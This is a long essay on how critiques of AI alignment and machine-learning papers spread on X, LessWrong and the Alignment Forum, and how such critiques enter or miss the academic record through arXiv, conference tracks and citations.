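| Item | Count | When |
|---|---|---|
| Thread on X announcing the forecasting bot | Over 500,000 views | Within two days, September 2024 |
| FutureSearch's critique on LessWrong | 182 karma | 27 October 2026 |
| Link to the "Hot Mess" work on Hacker News | 241 points, 79 comments | About four days after posting, February 2026 |
| Marcus's essay disputing the Apple rebuttal | About 90,000 readers | 2025 |

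The forecasting announcement very probably reached many more people than the critique by nikos and colleagues at FutureSearch, but views on X and forum karma measure different things. A view means that the post appeared on a screen, perhaps for a second. Karma comes from votes by account holders, and most readers of a forum post neither have an account nor vote. The figures therefore don't show that the announcement was thousands of times as successful, or how many more people it persuaded.

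A post's karma doesn't show how many people voted. A post with 182 karma and no downvotes could have been upvoted by 182 newcomers or by as few as 12 people with the strongest votes. Some users also check the current score before voting and don't upvote a post if they think it already has enough karma. The votes are therefore not independent, and a score of 182 may partly reflect what readers thought the total should be.

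FutureSearch's score of 182 reflects over two years of voting, while the view count covers only two days. Scores from different years are hard to compare even when the posts are the same age. *revisiting the karma system*, a post on the EA Forum, a sister site for the effective altruism movement, argues that weighted votes cause substantial inflation. Users' votes become stronger as they gain karma, so newer posts collect more points. The writer's own strong vote had reached five points, almost six, after fewer than a dozen top-level posts. The argument is based on one user's experience rather than a study, but the mechanism would work the same way on LessWrong. A critique of CCS from 2023 and one of "Hot Mess" from 2026 could have equal scores even if readers liked the older one more.

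### Does attacking a paper pay?

People who distrust informal refutation often suspect that critics attack because attacks get attention. On X there is some reason to believe this. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist at Leibniz-HBI, argued in January 2026 that emotional content and insults quickly draw reactions, and that X's model has learned to favour posts that get quick reactions. He was giving an expert opinion about populist politics, not reporting a measurement.

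Li and Gao classed posts about the 2024 US election by the credibility of the website each one linked to. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0 per cent of all replies, reposts and quotes on low-credibility posts, compared with 46.4 per cent on high-credibility ones. The low-credibility posts got more reposts instead. X's score is a sum, so many predicted likes and reposts can make up for a lack of predicted replies.

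The researchers then rebuilt the 2023 algorithm and simulated how 2,500 posts of each kind would spread under different scoring rules. Changing the weights rarely helped, and 74.3 per cent of the 2,083 combinations widened the low-credibility posts' advantage in exposure. The weights that X published in August 2026 made no clear difference. The researchers had more success with a rule that reduced a post's whole score unless the software predicted enough replies and quotes. At a strict setting, this rule cut the low-credibility posts' share of exposure by about 8 per cent.

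Li and Gao treat replies as thoughtful because writing one takes more effort than clicking, but a reply can also be a one-word insult. Their study is also a simulation about political news and doesn't compare critics with supporters. Still, it describes one way a bad refutation could spread. People who disliked Apple's conclusion, for example, could enjoy Lawsen's joke and share it without checking the arithmetic, and a formula that adds up quick reactions would reward that.

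To find out whether criticizing alignment papers earns more karma or views than praising them, researchers would have to collect all the public responses to a large set of papers. Specialists would rate each response for accuracy without seeing its score or its author's name. The researchers could then compare critical responses with equally accurate favourable ones, adjusting for how well known each response's author was. Nobody seems to have done this for alignment. The six disputes can't replace such a study because they were included partly for the attention they drew, which leaves out critics who were ignored.

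The attention a critique gets doesn't always match its accuracy. Lawsen's comment reached the press within days despite its faulty formula. The August 2023 forum post that showed how unbalanced answers impair CCS was sound, yet two later teams working on the same kind of method didn't cite it.

Criticizing a paper on LessWrong also carried a risk for the critic. RobertM's critique of "Hot Mess" led to changes in the blog post, but he also had to correct his own post publicly. On X, no one can make a thread's author display a correction, and readers may see only the first post.

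### A popular post that its readers may not have understood

LessWrong's voters sometimes reward exciting but misleading claims as well as attacks. In 2020, a post did very well there after reporting that learning algorithms could emerge spontaneously inside a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. It sounded as if the network had unexpectedly invented a way to learn. But if a network can remember its recent rewards and trains on many related tasks, it earns more reward by adapting to each new task. How surprising the result is depends on the training setup, which the post described only at the end of its second section.

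Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, explained in a comment why he thought a post's main point was misleading. By then the post had a high score and the moderators had curated it. He saw this as a failure of the readers more than of the author, so he didn't ask people to downvote the post, since authors tend to take a downvote as a sign that they should feel bad about having written something. He later noted that people could withdraw their upvotes instead, but admitted that the author would see the same fall in the score.

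Another user replied that ordinary LessWrong readers couldn't be expected to know enough about reinforcement learning to see the problem. Shah agreed and said he had focused on the score from the Alignment Forum for that reason, because its voters are supposed to be specialists.

The same user suggested that laziness might explain some of the votes, since people could have skimmed the post and missed the setup. The user also thought it reasonable to upvote a curated or high-scoring post without reading it carefully, because its status should guarantee quality. Shah thought this likely but still "pretty bad". It wasn't the first time that readers would have drawn the wrong conclusion if he hadn't stepped in, though it was the most upvoted case. He added that it perhaps annoyed him more than it should, because people on LessWrong are so critical of academia and peer review.

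The user then pointed out that Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, had understood the post and upvoted it anyway, so the score didn't prove that the voters had been fooled. Shah estimated a 98 per cent chance that most voters had not understood the point. This was his impression, not a survey result, but Hubinger's vote doesn't contradict it, because Shah's estimate was about most voters, not all of them.

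The discussion also showed how votes and promotion can reinforce each other. The post first appeared only on LessWrong, and a moderator had apparently promoted it to the Alignment Forum by hand. Readers there could take the promotion as a sign that someone had checked the argument, while the moderator might have relied on the votes. The user proposed that moderators should make sure they understand a post before curating or promoting it, and ask the author to clarify if it is likely to mislead. Professional safety researchers should perhaps do the same before upvoting. A journal editor would assign this checking to particular people, but on the forum Shah did it because he happened to be annoyed enough to write a comment.

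### What a high score tells a reader

Upvotes are better evidence that a critique is accurate when voters can easily check it themselves. Anyone could see that the forecasting bot's lead over the crowd was smaller than the stated margin of error, so upvotes on that objection are decent evidence that it is sound. But readers had to open the code to confirm that the RLHF paper's reward model never received the text. Most people who upvote a critique like that are trusting whoever wrote it, so a hundred extra points add little evidence that it is correct.

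Agreement with the community is harder to rule out. The EA Forum post argues that concentrated voting power encourages groupthink, because a few people influence what everyone else sees. RobertM's conclusion would have suited LessWrong readers who already expected a misaligned superintelligence to be a schemer. But the DeepMind post on shutdown was more reassuring than many of those readers would have predicted, and it still drew serious discussion. Its authors were well known, so that case can't show how the forum would treat the same message from a stranger.

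Fast voting is also a problem because votes stay in place when a post changes. Anyone who upvoted RobertM's critique for its original claim about model size was supporting a weaker claim after his edit, unless they came back and changed their vote.

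## How informal refutations reach the academic record, or fail to

Someone who finds a paper on arXiv or in conference proceedings does not see a critique's karma or a thread's view count. Whether this reader learns of an objection depends on what the authors, the critics and other scholars did about it. The six disputes had five different outcomes among them, and some had more than one.

| Outcome | Example | What a later reader of the original sees |
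|---|---|---|
| The authors revise the paper | "Hot Mess" | New wording, with the old version still available but no reason for the change |
| A scholarly work cites the post | Thorstad's citation of DeepMind's shutdown post | Nothing, unless the reader looks up who cites the paper, finds Thorstad and follows his references |
| The critics publish a reviewed version | The critique of the RLHF paper | Nothing on the paper's conference page, though a web search for its title should also find the critique |
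| Others develop the point in a preprint | Farquhar's preprint on CCS | Nothing about the dispute in the paper, but the preprint is among the works that cite it |
| Nobody records it | Halawi's failed replication of the forecasting bot | The original claim without a correction |

The last row applies only to the replication, because Paleka's team did cite Halawi's thread on a different point. Of the five outcomes, only a revision changes the paper itself.

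### Revisions and withdrawals on arXiv

arXiv shows the newest version of a paper by default and lists the earlier ones in a submission history. A link without a version number therefore leads to the newest text. Critics who quote a first version should include its number, or readers who follow the link may find that the authors have already changed the wording and conclude that the critic misquoted them.

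arXiv's *Submission Version Availability* allows authors to correct an error in the text or append an erratum. Readers can learn what was wrong from an erratum, but they have to compare two versions to find a correction made in the text. In *To replace an article*, arXiv asks authors to give a reason for each new version in the "Comments" field, and warns that readers will otherwise "generally assume the worst". Its sample reasons are added references, corrected typos and a revised argument with unchanged results. None of them mentions who prompted the change. An author can therefore follow arXiv's rules by writing "terminology clarified", without crediting the forum commenter who called the old term misleading.

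Under arXiv's rules, authors can't change a paper secretly. Even an edit to the "Comments" field creates a new dated version, and only details such as a journal reference can be changed without one. But arXiv's daily emails to subscribers leave out revisions after the fifth version, so fewer people will notice a correction made after that.

Withdrawing a paper makes the problem much more visible. A withdrawal creates a new version without any text, which readers see first and which states who withdrew the paper and why. Earlier versions stay available under a banner that warns of the withdrawal, according to *Withdrawing an article*. Few authors withdraw papers. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) compiled a dataset of just over 14,000 withdrawn arXiv papers up to September 2024, fewer than the new papers arXiv received in that month. No author in the six disputes seems to have withdrawn a paper.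 Withdrawal would have been excessive in most cases, because the critics were right about some claims and wrong about others.

arXiv's staff can also withdraw a paper that violates its policies, or state their concern in the "Comments" field. These policies cover matters such as plagiarism and falsified data. An honest mistake in reasoning is unlikely to qualify, however clearly a critic has demonstrated it.

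### Getting a critique onto arXiv

Critics can't attach a note to somebody else's arXiv paper. A "comments-on" paper identifies the work it criticises, but the rules in *Policies for specific content types* don't provide for a notice on that work's page, so people who read the original paper may never find the critique.

With rare exceptions, arXiv accepts these comments only on works hosted on arXiv. Critics of the forecasting bot would have needed an exception or a complete paper of their own, because the Center for AI Safety's technical report was a file on Google Drive.

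arXiv's limit of two new papers a month may not last. Boboris calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI tools. The September submissions had generated almost 9,000 support tickets. The limit has not reduced the total so far, since arXiv received about 42,000 new papers in October, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

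arXiv gives every comment its own identifier, so each presumably counts toward the limit on new papers. The limit hardly affects a critic with a single rebuttal, but it is a greater obstacle to anyone who uses AI to check the code of many papers and wants to publish a short comment on each.

People posting in a section of arXiv for the first time also need an endorsement (Jones, 2026), so a statistician who has posted only in the statistics section would presumably need one to criticise a computer science paper. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told Jones that the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from submitting rubbish. But junior researchers can be good critics. The check of the RLHF paper, for example, began during an internship.

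In *Attention Authors*, arXiv announced that computer science position papers must pass peer review before it will post them. This rule would have delayed *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which argued that machine-learning conferences need a better way to correct published errors. *Position* appeared on arXiv in mid-2025, before NeurIPS, another of the largest machine-learning conferences, had accepted it for its position paper track.

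### Why conferences rarely correct papers

Journals have permanent editors who can attach a correction to a paper or retract it. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest machine-learning conferences generally have neither an editorial board with this power nor a procedure for adding errata. Nobody can make authors withdraw an accepted paper, and authors rarely do so voluntarily, even when they admit a mistake.

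In practice, an objection has to arrive before the authors submit their final version. Roger's question about the CCS figure apparently arrived in time, but the criticism of "Hot Mess" apparently came too late.

ICLR lets outsiders comment on submissions during the review process through OpenReview, a website that shows each paper together with its reviews. A critical comment there appears on the same page as the paper, which arXiv doesn't offer. But people who find the paper on arXiv or in the proceedings won't see the comment.

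Schaeffer and colleagues also think these comments carry too little weight. In 2024 Schaeffer commented that contradictory evidence had been intentionally suppressed in a paper submitted to ICLR. The area chair, who oversees a paper's reviews, rejected the paper, but someone more senior overruled that decision, and ICLR chose the paper as one of those it highlighted. This is Schaeffer's own account, and the team acknowledges that each of its anecdotes probably has another side.

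The RLHF critics may have missed a chance to use OpenReview. ICLR was probably still reviewing the paper when they privately sent the author their initial results, so a public comment would have shown the reviewers the problem too. But the results were preliminary, and a public accusation that turned out to be wrong would have been unfair to the authors.

NeurIPS has since created a place for one type of refutation through an official track at its 2026 meeting for papers that repeat published experiments. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* states that failures to reproduce a result are as valuable as confirmations. A paper must first pass review at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal that accepts submissions all year. A committee then checks only whether it suits the track.

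The RLHF critique might have qualified, since its writers reran the original experiment and then corrected it. RobertM's objection to the word "incoherence" would not have qualified, because he accepted the measurements and disputed their description. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore propose a separate "Refutations and Critiques" track that would also take objections to misleading conclusions. The track would link each accepted critique to the paper it criticises and involve that paper's authors in the review.

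### How ICLR selects blogposts

The ICLR blogposts track, which published the RLHF critique, already accepts criticism of this broader kind. ICLR justifies the track by citing problems with reproducibility and peer review, and researchers' incentive to oversell their results. Among other things, a post may explain a published paper, point out its shortcomings or report an idea that failed.

ICLR selects blog posts much as it selects papers. Authors write the post in a common template and submit it for double-blind review, in which reviewers and authors don't know each other's names. For the 2025 meeting, ICLR received 96 posts and accepted 48, according to its *Announcing Accepted Blogposts*. Accepted posts go on the track's website, and their writers can present a poster at the conference. This gives them something to list on a CV, which a LessWrong post usually doesn't.

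Blind review works poorly for a refutation that is already famous or easy to find. The RLHF critique had the same title on LessWrong as at ICLR. Reviewers who searched for that title would have found the critics' names, along with readers' comments and votes.

The track has stricter rules on conflicts of interest than the forums do. Writers must declare any connection, friendly or hostile, to the paper they discuss and to its authors. ICLR's examples are the writer's current institution and people they have worked with in the past three years. These don't include a competing method or an earlier paper with the opposite result, although such a stake was more common in the six disputes. Reviewers must also judge whether a post is "sufficiently critical and objective".

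In 2025, at least, ICLR also banned posts that advertise their writers' earlier publications. The aim is sensible, but the ban can discourage useful disclosures. It may be why the conference version of the RLHF critique no longer mentions that one of the critics had published on a related danger.

Even a reviewed critique may reach few of the original paper's readers. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a critique, published in the respected peer-reviewed journal *Distill*, of a well-known paper on why small changes to an image can fool a classifier. The critique had 2 per cent as many citations as the paper. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because many researchers cite a paper for reasons unrelated to the disputed claim. But it suggests that most people who cited the paper either didn't know about the critique or didn't think it worth mentioning.

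### Do scholars cite forum posts?

A scholar can bring a forum post into the academic record by citing it, without an editor deciding to include it. Nobody seems to have published a count of the scholarly papers that cite LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, or of those that cite a post there as a refutation. The six disputes include too few citations to estimate a rate.

Counting citations of forum refutations would be possible but laborious. The same post can have an address on each of the two forums and others on mirror sites, so a search would have to cover all of them. Some papers put the link in a footnote or give only a title. Researchers would then have to read each citation in context, since many papers presumably cite forum posts for an idea or a definition rather than a refutation. To find out whether refutations get lost, they would also need a list of sound critiques that nobody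 cited, and no database contains one.

A citation also helps only people who look for it. To find the DeepMind post, someone who reads Palisade's preprint on shutdown resistance has to check which later works cite the preprint, open Thorstad's paper and notice the post in his references. When others develop a criticism in a preprint, it is easier to find, because that preprint cites the original paper. But the original may have hundreds of citations, and readers can rarely tell from the titles which works criticize it.

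Without a good summary, readers may have to reconstruct a dispute themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for turning documents into lists of numbers. The paper that introduced it has almost 14,000 citations, but its second author has said publicly that the first author's results were not reproducible. Readers had to piece this together from comments on several websites until Raff and Farris did so in a 2023 paper.

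### "Digital frontier justice"

Schaeffer and colleagues call refutations on blogs and social media "digital frontier justice." They object that no independent expert checks such criticism, that it has no permanent archive, and that the critic with the larger following may win regardless of the evidence. They add that arguments often turn personal and that researchers who don't use a given platform can't take part.

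They think this harms both sides. An unfounded accusation can damage the reputation of someone whose work is sound, while researchers who did publish a flawed paper can point out that their work passed peer review and the criticism didn't, then wait until people lose interest.

One of their examples concerns optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. In 2024 Liu and colleagues presented one that they said was better than a widely used older one. Such a comparison is fair only if both optimizers run with well-chosen settings, such as the size of each adjustment. Suppose the new optimizer reaches a target in 50,000 steps and the old one in 100,000. If the old one would have needed only 55,000 with better settings, nearly all of the apparent advantage comes from poor tuning.

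A researcher named Jordan found that Liu's team had tuned the older optimizer badly. Jordan said publicly that the research community wouldn't value a paper about this, and documented the finding only on Twitter, now X. Readers of the optimizer paper will therefore find no mention of the problem.

Schaeffer and colleagues cited Jordan's posts in a NeurIPS paper, so the finding is now in the academic record. But they don't report how much of the new optimizer's advantage disappeared with proper tuning. Readers still depend on the posts for that, and Jordan could delete them.

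The team acknowledges that it relies partly on anecdotes and personal experience, because hardly any peer-reviewed research exists on how scientists criticise papers after publication. It lists five areas of research in which a prominent paper or group of papers drew public criticism, and in three of those areas its own members wrote some of the refutations. They know the difficulties at first hand, but they would also benefit from a prestigious track for such work.

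The complaint about archives applies more to X than to the forums, where a post keeps a stable URL, with the discussion below it. Readers still mostly have to trust authors to mention later edits, as RobertM and FutureSearch both did.

The lack of independent checking is a weakness. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues claimed in a published refutation that a method for protecting image classifiers against manipulated pictures was not robust, but they later found errors in their own experiments and revised their conclusions. If a reviewer had examined the experiments beforehand, the first version might never have come out. But reviewers also miss things. Review at ICLR did not remove the contradiction between the RLHF critique's main conclusion and its ablation.

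According to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, the organisers of the planned Alignment journal had begun inviting papers and meant to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. The journal should provide more expert review, but the organisers had no plans to accept replications of experiments at the start.

### The case for forums

A critic who submits to an annual conference must wait for its next deadline and then several months for a decision. By then, other teams may have spent a year building on the disputed result. RobertM's post appeared within a week of the "Hot Mess" paper, and the post's main objection was sound. A reviewed version would probably have had fewer mistakes, but it would almost certainly have come too late to get Anthropic's team to revise the blog post while people were still reading it.

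Posts also take little effort, which may matter even more. Jordan evidently didn't think a paper about the badly tuned optimizer was worth the trouble. If a paper had been the only option, other people might never have heard about the problem. Critics also need persistence to get through formal review. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a researcher named Kirsch, who chose TMLR because it explicitly invites reproducibility studies and still had to argue forcefully with reviewers who were indifferent to the paper in question.

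Authors can also answer their critics directly on a forum, as one of the CCS paper's authors answered Roger. Readers can compare both sides and correct the critic, as Johnston corrected RobertM. No editor had asked Johnston to check the critique, so its error might have remained if the critique had been less popular.

Critics can use both routes, as Chandna and colleagues did. Readers got the warning months earlier than they would have from the conference alone, and scholars got a reviewed version to cite. But the critics dropped Wen's reply from the conference version. The reviewers, whose job included judging whether the post was objective, would have had good reason to ask them to restore it.
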